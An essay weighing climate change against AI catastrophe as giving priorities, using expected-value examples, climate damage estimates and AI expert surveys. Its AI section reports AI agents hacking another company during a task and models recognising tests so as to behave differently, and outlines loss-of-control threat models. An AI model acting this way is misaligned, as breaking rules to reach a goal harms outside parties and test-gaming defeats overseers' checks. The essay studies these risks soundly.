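# Comparing the priority of climate change and AI risk under deep uncertainty

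## The question and the ideas it rests on

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both human-made risks, and the people who work on them compete for some of the same money, talent and political attention. Donors, researchers and governments have to decide, if only by default, which should get additional effort. They disagree, and many do so despite accepting much the same evidence.

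Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, both accept the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that reviews climate science for its 195 member governments. They have also read the same forecasts of AI progress and believe them to about the same degree. Each has a thousand dollars to give away. Ruth gives hers to a climate programme, Omar gives his to a programme that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe, and each thinks the other has made a mistake. They may agree less than they think, with Omar giving an AI catastrophe a much higher probability than Ruth does. But perhaps two people could give the same probability to every outcome and still choose different programmes, in which case something other than probability would have to explain their choices.

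Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, described two almost separate groups of scientifically literate people, one alarmed by warming and the other by AI. The groups had little real exchange with each other, and expectations varied widely within each. Harlan (2026), in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, an article on whether AI has overtaken climate change as a threat to human survival, quoted a member of each camp. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, thought AI posed the greater risk of bringing humanity to an end. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy in California, answered that the climate threat is not hypothetical because it is already killing people. Ord and Stokes can both be right, because he is talking about the worst that might happen and she about deaths that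 have already happened, but neither remark shows where Ruth's thousand dollars would do the most good.

### Credences and expected value

A *credence* is how strongly someone believes something, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The term is used in Bayesian epistemology, the study of how credences should fit together and change with evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "degree of belief" for the same thing. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, counts credence among the belief-like attitudes, which represent how the world is without implying any particular feeling about it or level of justification. Someone with a credence of 0.05 in an AI catastrophe may therefore feel dread or calm, and may have based that number on ten years of modelling or on a hunch.

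This makes it hard to infer people's credences from what they write. In *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter from the Indian newspaper *Mint*, Bhattacharya and Bera called the odds people were then giving for an AI catastrophe unscientific but high enough to take seriously, and still argued that we should fear climate change more. They may have a low credence in an AI catastrophe, or a middling one that they give little weight because they distrust how people arrived at the odds.

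The difference between two kinds of credence matters to donors. An *outcome credence* is about what will happen, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, while an *effect credence* is about how much a given action would change what happens. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was alarmed about AI but unsure what would reduce the risk. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported that he called climate change a huge risk too, but thought AI "might end up being more urgent". The remedy for climate change seemed obvious to him, which was to stop burning carbon, but about AI he said that "it's not at all clear what you should do". He concluded that people should put a lot of resources into finding out what to do, though someone equally alarmed could infer from the same uncertainty that money spent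 on AI safety will mostly be wasted.

Credences alone are not enough to rank priorities, because they don't measure how much each outcome matters. The standard way to combine probability and value is to calculate an action's *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability.

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the value of the first possible consequence of action A, p₁ is the credence that A would lead to it, and so on. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) gives the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The trip's expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. The v's in this example measure one person's enjoyment, but she argues that the same arithmetic works for moral value, so v can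 also measure the good a donation does. Going to the beach does not affect the weather, whereas a safety programme is meant to change how likely a catastrophe is. The p's therefore have to be credences about what would happen if one funded the programme, and the result has to be compared with what would happen if one did not.

### Priority and the standing example

*Priority* means a problem's rank as a use of the next unit of money or work, not its size. A modest problem with a cheap remedy may therefore have higher priority than an enormous one that another thousand dollars would not reduce. Many public arguments confuse priority with size. The commentator Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, called AI the bigger priority but denied that this made climate change unimportant. He complained that people comparing the two argue about magnitude when the real difference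 is time. He argued that AI is advancing faster than laws and institutions, so choices in the next few years could shape how societies handle everything else. This is a claim about what effort now would achieve, so one can accept it and still think that climate change will do more harm in total.

Buchak analyses, among other choices, one between a programme with a known, high probability of doing some good and a programme that further reduces an already small probability of nuclear annihilation. The choice between climate and AI work is often similar, but not always, since some climate work addresses unlikely extremes and some AI work has immediate benefits. If we treat the climate programme as the safer bet, Ruth and Omar's choice looks like this.

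- The climate programme does 100 units of good with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
- The AI programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 200,000 units from 5.0% to 4.9%. Its expected value is (0.050 − 0.049) × 200,000 = 200.

Both programmes cost the same, and a unit is any fixed amount of good. The numbers are invented to show how each rule for choosing works; they are not estimates about climate change or AI.

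The AI programme ranks first by expected value, at 200 units to 90. The expected loss from the AI catastrophe, one measure of the problem's size, is 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 units. The programme removes a fiftieth of that loss, or 200 units, and only this reduction counts towards priority. Convincing Ruth that the expected loss is 10,000 units would therefore not bring Omar any closer to persuading her to give.

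### Three versions of the credence explanation

The guess about Ruth and Omar can now take a more exact form. The *credence explanation* is the claim that people who rank problems differently do so because their credences differ. It comes in three strengths:

- (a) only their outcome credences differ;
- (b) their outcome credences or their effect credences differ;
- (c) their credences or their values differ, where "values" means how good or bad they take each outcome to be.

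Version (a) makes the strongest claim, because it allows only one source of disagreement. Version (c) allows the most sources, so it is the hardest to refute. The running example can show each source separately. The first row below gives Omar's figures for the AI programme, and the other rows show three ways Ruth could reach the opposite ranking. The climate programme is worth 90 in every row.

| | Chance of catastrophe without the programme | Chance with it | Units lost in a catastrophe | Expected value of the AI programme | Ranked first |
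|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5.0% | 4.9% | 200,000 | 200 | AI |
| Ruth, lower outcome credence | 0.04% | 0% | 200,000 | 80 | Climate |
| Ruth, lower effect credence | 5.0% | 4.99% | 200,000 | 20 | Climate |
| Ruth, smaller loss | 5.0% | 4.9% | 50,000 | 50 | Climate |

In the row with the lower outcome credence, the AI programme loses even though it is assumed to remove the whole risk. With these values the break-even point is 90 ÷ 200,000, or 0.045%. If someone's credence in the catastrophe is below that figure, the outcome credence alone is enough to rank the AI programme lower, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. Above 0.045%, the ranking also depends on how much of the risk the programme would remove.

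In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that any rational estimate of p(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, "should be minuscule", and that climate change is the existential risk to worry about. Their main reason is that nobody has a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, so expecting it soon is speculation. The lack of a roadmap is a good reason not to be confident that AGI will arrive soon, but it takes a further argument to show that the chance is nearly zero. They call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", which does not mean that it is very unlikely.

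Their article is a very clear case for version (a), but even it doesn't show that the outcome credence alone determines their priorities. They might not put AI first even if someone persuaded them to raise that credence to 5%. They also argue that the race to build AGI worsens warming through its energy demand, which they expect to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. For someone with that view, slowing the race is also a climate measure. The standing example leaves out such overlaps and treats the two programmes as separate.

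Version (a) is easy to test, because it fails if two people have the same outcome credences but rank the problems differently. Omar and the Ruth in the third row would be such a pair. A simple survey could show whether many real people resemble them by asking respondents for their probability of catastrophe and their ranking, then checking how closely the two are related. Testing version (b) requires more questions, because respondents also have to say what they think an extra dollar would change.

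Version (c) is a different kind of claim because it follows from arithmetic, and no survey could overturn it. Suppose Ruth and Omar both choose by expected value between the same two programmes. If they value every outcome alike, the v's in the formula are the same for both, and if their credences also match, so are the p's. They then get the same totals and must rank the programmes in the same order. So if they rank the programmes differently, they must differ in some credence or some value.

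A disagreement could fall outside (c) if one of those suppositions fails. For example, people may have different options, as a hydrologist and a software engineer with a spare hour do, whatever they believe. That kind of disagreement seems fairly shallow, since each could approve of the other's choice. The disagreement is deeper if Ruth and Omar agree on every credence and every value but use different rules to choose. Buchak argues that rational people may do this, for instance by giving the worse possible results more weight than their probabilities alone would. "Values" here covers only how good or bad the outcomes are, because if it also covered such caution, (c) would be true whatever anybody did and would explain nothing.

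### Deep uncertainty and model uncertainty

The expected-value formula also needs one number for each p, and in both fields there is reason to doubt that anyone has them all. *Deep uncertainty*, roughly as the IPCC defines it, is the state in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities, or the values at stake. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by scientists who have worked on the panel's reports, calls climate change an archetypal case. The paper also repeats the panel's verdict that human-induced climate change is "virtually certain", but much about its effects remains uncertain. Climate scientists can project the global mean temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a particular watershed, which is what a city worried about floods needs to know. The scientists behind the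 IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios refused to say which scenario was most likely, even when pressed, because they thought any such probabilities would mislead.

*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which model of a system is right, as distinct from doubt about the inputs to one model. For example, Hattiangadi and colleagues dispute a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including Hinton, predict that AI systems will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that an "intelligence explosion", a steep acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, will soon follow. Someone who predicted 2032 instead would be disputing an input. Hattiangadi and colleagues dispute the model. They argue that progress also depends on hardware design, data, and perhaps discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made, and that a shortage of any of these could delay progress no matter how much of the research AI systems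 do. More data on how much code AI systems write would help estimate the date but would do little to show which model is right.

Deep uncertainty can concern models of an action's effects as well as models of the catastrophe. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a brief from RAND, the American research organisation that developed several methods for such cases, describes deep uncertainty as partly a question of which model is best "for relating actions to consequences". Effect credences rest on models of that kind. Two people might agree on a 5% chance of the catastrophe without agreeing on how to work out a programme's effect on that chance.

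The definition covers two different conditions, not knowing and not agreeing. Ruth and Omar may each have a definite credence even if they cannot agree, and the credence explanation then readily applies to them. But if they do not know, there may be no definite credence to compare. Suppose they both think the evidence supports any cut in the risk between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points, and favours no figure in that range over another. The expected value of the AI programme then runs from 20 to 200. The climate programme's 90 falls within that range, so the formula does not rank one programme above the other. Ruth and Omar could both accept the whole range, agree on the value of every outcome, and still give to different programmes.

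## What is agreed and what is modelled about climate change and AI

Neither problem leads to catastrophe in a single step. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, warming damages economies, and enough damage might bring societies down. With AI, the usual worry is that developers build very capable systems, that people lose control of them or misuse them, and that a catastrophe follows. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities along the way, each conditional on the steps before it. For a single route to an AI catastrophe:

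P(catastrophe) = P(capable systems) × P(loss of control or misuse, given capable systems) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Omar could reach his 5% by giving these steps probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%. Ruth could accept the 50% but give the other two 2% and 4%, which produces her 0.04% from the earlier table. They would then agree about how capable AI will become, but their probabilities of catastrophe would still differ more than a hundredfold. The evidence therefore needs to be judged by which steps it covers as well as by how much of it there is.

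Expert agreement and models can each support a probability, but one can exist without the other. Experts may agree about something nobody can model, or they may have several credible models that give different answers.

### From emissions to warming

Scientists can reconstruct past emissions from records of fuel use and land clearance. Future emissions depend on policy, technology and economic growth, so researchers mostly explore them through scenarios, though some analysts also estimate how likely each scenario is. By 2022, many regarded a middling scenario called RCP4.5, which implies about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, as business as usual. One estimate put the chance of the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, which implies about 4.4°C, at less than 5% under the policies of the time.

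The step from emissions to warming is the best understood in either causal chain. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, states that human activities have unequivocally caused global warming, which had reached about 1.1°C in the decade to 2020. Its best estimate of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

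Scientists can be this specific because they mostly understand the physical laws that govern the climate and can check their models against changes in the distant past. The remaining range is still wide enough to matter, since its top is 60% higher than its bottom. But for any given path of emissions, climate scientists can give a probability distribution for the warming, and nobody has anything as good for the steps that follow.

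### From warming to economic damage

One of the two main ways economists estimate climate damage is to add up the effects sector by sector. Takakura and colleagues, for example, counted changes in farm productivity, undernourishment, heat deaths, heating and cooling, workers' health, power generation, and river and coastal flooding. Their total was roughly 2% of global GDP in 2100 under RCP4.5 and 5 to 10% under RCP8.5.

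Other economists look for a statistical relation between past weather and past growth and project it forward. Burke and colleagues did this in 2015 and got a much larger figure, with GDP in 2100 about 25% lower than it would be without climate change and a 5% chance that it would be 60% lower. This method includes effects that the sector method misses because nobody thought to list them. But it treats a lasting change in climate like a run of hot years, and people may adapt to a new climate in ways that they don't adapt to one hot summer.

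All these percentages compare 2100 with climate change to 2100 without it. If incomes would otherwise triple by then, a 25% loss leaves people 2.25 times as rich as today, and even a 60% loss leaves them 1.2 times as rich. Average living standards can therefore rise despite a large percentage loss. The IPCC reviewed the estimates and declined to give a robust range because the results vary widely and the methods are hard to compare.

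The best-known recent estimate of economic losses from climate change has been retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a paper in *Nature* that projected a 19% loss of global income by mid-century, or $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted it on 3 December 2025, when other papers had already cited it 168 times (Retraction Watch, 2025).

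One of the two faults critics found was in the data for Uzbekistan. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The later figures came from a different source, so the data contained a large, spurious jump between 1999 and 2000. The *Nature* study had projected a 62% loss of global GDP by 2100, about three times similar earlier estimates. When the critics removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss was in line with those estimates.

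The other fault was that Kotz and his co-authors' uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so a hundred regions provide less information than a hundred independent observations would, and they had not properly allowed for this. Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, argued that a proper correction would leave the results statistically insignificant.

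The authors then corrected the Uzbek data, added controls, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. Their central estimate for mid-century moved from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the authors would submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the changes did not resolve his objection, because distant regions in the same economic zone can also rise and fall together, and the new method ignores those links. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance.

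PIK (2025) told the same outlet that the authors stand by their qualitative conclusions, including that the damage outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy. Studies with other data and methods, some of them by the critics, also find substantial damage, which supports the authors on the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, because if the critics' calculation is right, a single country in the dataset roughly tripled a global projection for 2100.

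### From damage to collapse

Standard damage models do not include societal collapse caused by climate damage. In 2022 a group of effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, argued about whether these models can still be used to set an upper bound on that risk.

A climate scientist opened the debate with a hypothetical calculation in which warming by 2100 has a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 6°C. If civilisation collapses permanently only above 6°C, the risk of collapse is 1%. If there is a 2% chance that 3°C would be enough, the risk becomes 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%. A slight doubt about how much warming societies can withstand therefore roughly doubles the risk, even though the warming probabilities are unchanged.

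The damage models cannot remove that doubt, the scientist argued, because they rarely include war or mass migration, which would probably be central to any collapse. A simulation that excludes asteroid impacts by design gives no reason to think that an asteroid will miss. Estimates therefore rely heavily on intuition, and people's intuitions vary enormously. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000. The environmental writer Mark Lynas gave a 30 to 40% chance of global collapse at 3°C. Combining his lower figure with a 50% chance of reaching 3°C and a 50% chance that the collapse is permanent gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5%, not far below Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. The scientist did not endorse that number and claimed only that such an estimate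 was not obviously unreasonable.

One critic pointed to the sector studies and asked what Takakura and colleagues could have left out that would make their total wrong by a factor of twenty. He argued that indirect effects usually grow with direct ones, and that a direct cost of about 5% of GDP puts moderate warming in the same class as bad housing regulation or too little spending on research, which few people regard as causes of nuclear war. Another critic argued that if a cascade into war and mass migration would have to begin with failing supplies of food, water or energy, and the models show only small disturbances to those supplies, the cascade would not start. He agreed that the models would stop being reliable if they predicted, say, a halving of food production.

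The scientist replied that the disturbances might look small because the models leave out the feedbacks that would enlarge them. As long as that is plausible, a small result can't show that the feedbacks are safe to ignore.

I think the critics showed that anyone who expects a collapse at 3°C through direct damage to farming or health has to explain why the sector studies are so wrong. Lynas seems to have had direct damage in mind, and one critic also accused him of misreading a study of American crops. The critics' argument about indirect damage is weaker, because it also assumes that only a large loss to the whole world economy could set off a war. A 5% worldwide loss could include a far greater loss in one fragile country with nuclear weapons, which a global total would not show.

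The historical record is also inconclusive. The world had warmed by nearly a degree since 1980 while living standards rose, and one critic took this as evidence that another two degrees would be survivable. Someone else pointed out that the same argument could be used to defend AI, which had also improved for decades while people grew richer. The IPCC finds that other causes dominate existing civil conflicts and that the statistical link with extreme weather is weak, but it expects drought in particular to matter more as warming increases.

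Another objection is that severe climate damage will probably come after 2050, and by then advanced AI or biotechnology may have made carbon removal cheap or caused a catastrophe of its own. On that view, how likely someone thinks a climate collapse is depends partly on when they expect powerful AI. Ruth and Omar may therefore disagree about the climate because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive.

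### Capable AI systems

The evidence on AI is strongest at the start of the causal chain, where developers can observe what a system does. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) draws on AI companies' own figures. Its co-authors include Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Nobody outside the companies has fully checked these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

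Hattiangadi and colleagues dispute this paper, but its official summary is more cautious than their account of it. The summary attributes to "some experts" the view that full automation could come within a few years, and says that an intelligence explosion *could* follow.

If AI systems did all AI research, whether software progress sped up or slowed down would depend largely on the returns to research effort, written *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Better software would act as a larger research workforce, because the same computers could run more or better AI researchers. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency, which adds more research capacity than went in, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, progress continues but slows down.

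董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news story on the paper, that Chan and his co-authors cite historical data from three areas of AI research that put *r*, the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI systems fully automated the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions matter because the data come from a period when humans did the research and made the easier discoveries first.

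In September 2026, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calculating that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than the best current data suggest just to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, research has diminishing returns, faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet of an acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of progress had become more expensive.

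A later study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, bears on the last of Naam's reasons. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its staff and records. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

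That is evidence of an acceleration at one company, and it weakens Naam's case to that extent. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because we would also expect a one-off doubling from a very good tool. The measurements are also open to dispute, because METR used Anthropic's own index of capability and Anthropic removed a good deal of data from the public report. Some sceptics attribute the gains to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for *training* was not the cause, but companies also use computing power to run experiments, so both claims may be true.

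Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, expects the sceptics to be surprised. In 2023, AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by 2026, he says, they had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks AI research is like mathematics in that persistence yields many fairly easy gains. The analogy has some force, although testing an idea in AI research, unlike checking a proof, can require an expensive training run.

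Forecasts of general capability are less stable than the measurements. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But asked when it would be possible to automate every *occupation*, respondents gave a date of 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. That gap is much larger than any change between rounds, so I would not rely heavily on either date.

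### Loss of control and misuse

Chan and colleagues describe several ways rapid AI progress could go wrong. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt, leading to AI-enabled pandemics or attacks on critical infrastructure. Humans might have so little oversight of automated research that they permanently lose control of very capable systems. A company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one and escape the usual checks on its power, and rivals who expected this might start a conflict to prevent it.

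The evidence for this part of the chain consists of incidents, tests and arguments. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem. The incident shows that AI agents can break serious rules together in pursuit of a task. It would be a much larger step to conclude that such systems could keep control against determined human opposition, or would try to.

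The argument for taking that step is roughly that people set an AI system's goals, but the system may pick dangerous or illegal means to reach them. As systems become more reliable, companies and governments give them more decisions, including military ones, and so more power. Sufficiently capable systems could then hack, build bioweapons or seize infrastructure. Each premise has some support from past events. But the conclusion also requires mistakes to become harder to correct as systems improve, and nobody has measured whether they do. Developers may learn to correct systems faster than the systems become dangerous.

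The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review led by Bengio, judged in February that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. If a system behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

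The pathway to harm is easier to follow for misuse, because it involves familiar kinds of people and actions, with better tools. AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. It is harder to determine how much AI would help a malicious group with less skill and no proper laboratory, and the risk depends heavily on this.

### From loss of control to catastrophe

AI risk research has no equivalent of climate economics' damage models, themselves disputed, for the last step, which is estimating how many deaths a given degree of lost control would cause. No one has data on this relationship and no safe experiment could produce any, so surveys are the nearest substitute.

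AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. In the general question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% in the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

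The median summarises respondents' estimates of something without precedent and is not a measurement of the risk. The survey paper warns that expert accuracy on such questions is uncertain. The response rate was 10%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The answers date from December 2024, before the advances in automated research that Chan and colleagues describe.

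The survey does show that worry about extreme outcomes is common among AI researchers and that they have no shared estimate. They also disagree about what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, though 72% wanted more safety research. More of them were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are consistent, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more about something else, but quoting just one of them gives a misleading picture of the field.

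Definitions cause a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in repeated rounds. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, meant something far worse when he wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The AI Impacts, Delphi and Hubinger figures therefore describe different events over different periods.

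### How each field arrives at agreement

Agreement is also harder to identify in AI because no institution has the job of producing it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds plenty of work in AI that produces evidence, a little that synthesises it, and no established process for forming a consensus about it.

The IPCC has had a process for building scientific consensus since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering their discipline, region and institution. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote. When they can't agree, they report the disagreement in standard terms for uncertainty. Outside experts review the drafts several times. The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, had 96 expert authors and the backing of 30 countries,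 but Bommasani describes it as a synthesis of evidence. It can record an existing consensus but was not designed to create one. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI modelled partly on the IPCC, though the panel's exact role was still unclear when Bommasani wrote.

A consensus process can make clear how far experts agree, but it can't supply missing evidence, as the IPCC's refusal to give a range for economic damage shows. In AI, outsiders have to work out the extent of agreement from surveys and open letters, which makes it easy for each side to find a group of experts who support it. The table summarizes the evidence at each step.

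| Step | Degree of agreement | Kind of model or evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate:** emissions | Strong on past emissions, weak on future ones | Records, and scenarios of policy and growth | Probabilities for the scenarios |
| **Climate:** warming | Very strong on the human cause, good on its likely size | Physical models, checked against observations and the distant past | Upper end of climate sensitivity |
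| **Climate:** economic damage | Broad on substantial harm, weak on its size | Sector-by-sector totals and statistical studies of past weather | Adaptation, and effects outside the data |
| **Climate:** social collapse | Weak | Arguments that extend the damage estimates | War, migration and cascading failures |
| **AI:** capable systems | Strong on recent progress, weak on its future speed | Tests, company data and models of research returns | Independent data, and returns under full automation |
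| **AI:** loss of control or misuse | Moderate that the risk is real, weak on its likelihood | Incidents, tests and causal arguments | Whether correction gets harder as systems improve |
| **AI:** catastrophe | Weak | Expert surveys and arguments | Any tested model of how lost control leads to mass harm |

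## How consensus and models should shape a credence

Ruth has never run a climate model, and Omar has never trained an AI system. Like nearly everyone with a view on these risks, they get most of their beliefs from experts and models they could not check themselves. How much they should rely on a group of experts depends on how its members came to agree, and how much they should rely on a model depends on how likely it is to be wrong.

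### When agreement is strong evidence

An expert's warning is evidence of danger if the expert is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of 10% in some danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. She hears a warning from an expert who is twice as likely to give one if the danger exists as if it doesn't. Her odds double to 2 to 9, a credence of about 18%. Warnings from two more such experts, judging independently, would raise her odds to 8 to 9, or about 47%. But if those two only repeated what the first expert told them, her credence should stay at about 18%.

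Agreement that humans are warming the planet rests on largely independent evidence, because physical theory, temperature records and evidence from the distant past support it separately. Agreement among papers that relied on the figures in the retracted *Nature* study on climate damage is less independent, because they share a source. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises the same problem for AI, arguing that a count of experts with the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence.

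A good track record can make up for some lack of independence. Of 17 projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly predicted warming and 10 matched the observed rate. AI researchers have a worse record, with errors in both directions. Many who entered the field in the 1950s and 1960s expected far more than they had achieved by 1973, but since 2017 progress has been faster than most people expected. This record is a reason to trust their forecasts less, but it doesn't show whether to adjust them up or down.

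Self-selection is harder to correct for. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. Climate science may likewise attract people who already worry about the environment, but their forecasts can eventually be checked against the weather, whereas there is no series of past AI catastrophes against which to check forecasts of a future one for shared bias.

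Expertise also covers only some steps of a causal chain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, judged that Coxon could speak to what people at those companies think, but that some of his claims went beyond his expertise. Similarly, an atmospheric physicist has no special authority on whether a drought will start a war.

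Some sceptics point instead to past predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI as dangers that people expected to destroy civilisation. None has done so. This record should make us suspicious of how such ideas spread, but it is weak evidence about any one of them, as the essay partly concedes. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so people will always find that every earlier one failed. The argument also applies to both risks that Ruth and Omar are comparing, so it favours neither.

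### Agreement on a low risk and lack of agreement

If well-placed experts independently agree that a risk is low, that is a reason to have a low credence in it. A lack of agreement is not a reason for a low credence, a high one, or 50%.

Forecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. A reader could accurately describe this as either "no consensus that AI threatens extinction" or "no consensus that it doesn't".

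The tournament did not ask about extinction from climate change, so it has no figure for that risk. In a discussion on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader quoted the organisers' reason: experts had advised them that climate impacts would be too slow to meet their definition of a catastrophe, which required 10% of humanity to die within five years. Someone who saw only the published tables might mistake the missing figure for a judgment that the risk is negligible.

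### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked why the case for an AI catastrophe had nothing like the models behind climate science. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over humans, and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen replied on his blog Marginal Revolution with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and asked for one of Hendrycks's argument. He wanted it to reflect that selection may favour helpfulness over ruthlessness, because people will, at least at first, keep and recommend the systems that please them. He also wanted it to include people's ability to design incentives for AI systems, as employers do for their staff.

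Tyler Cowen soon made this demand more generally. The forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him from the podcast EconTalk. He said that people can inspect many models of COVID and climate change and test them against data, but that after some twenty years of serious discussion about AI catastrophe, "there isn't a single model done".

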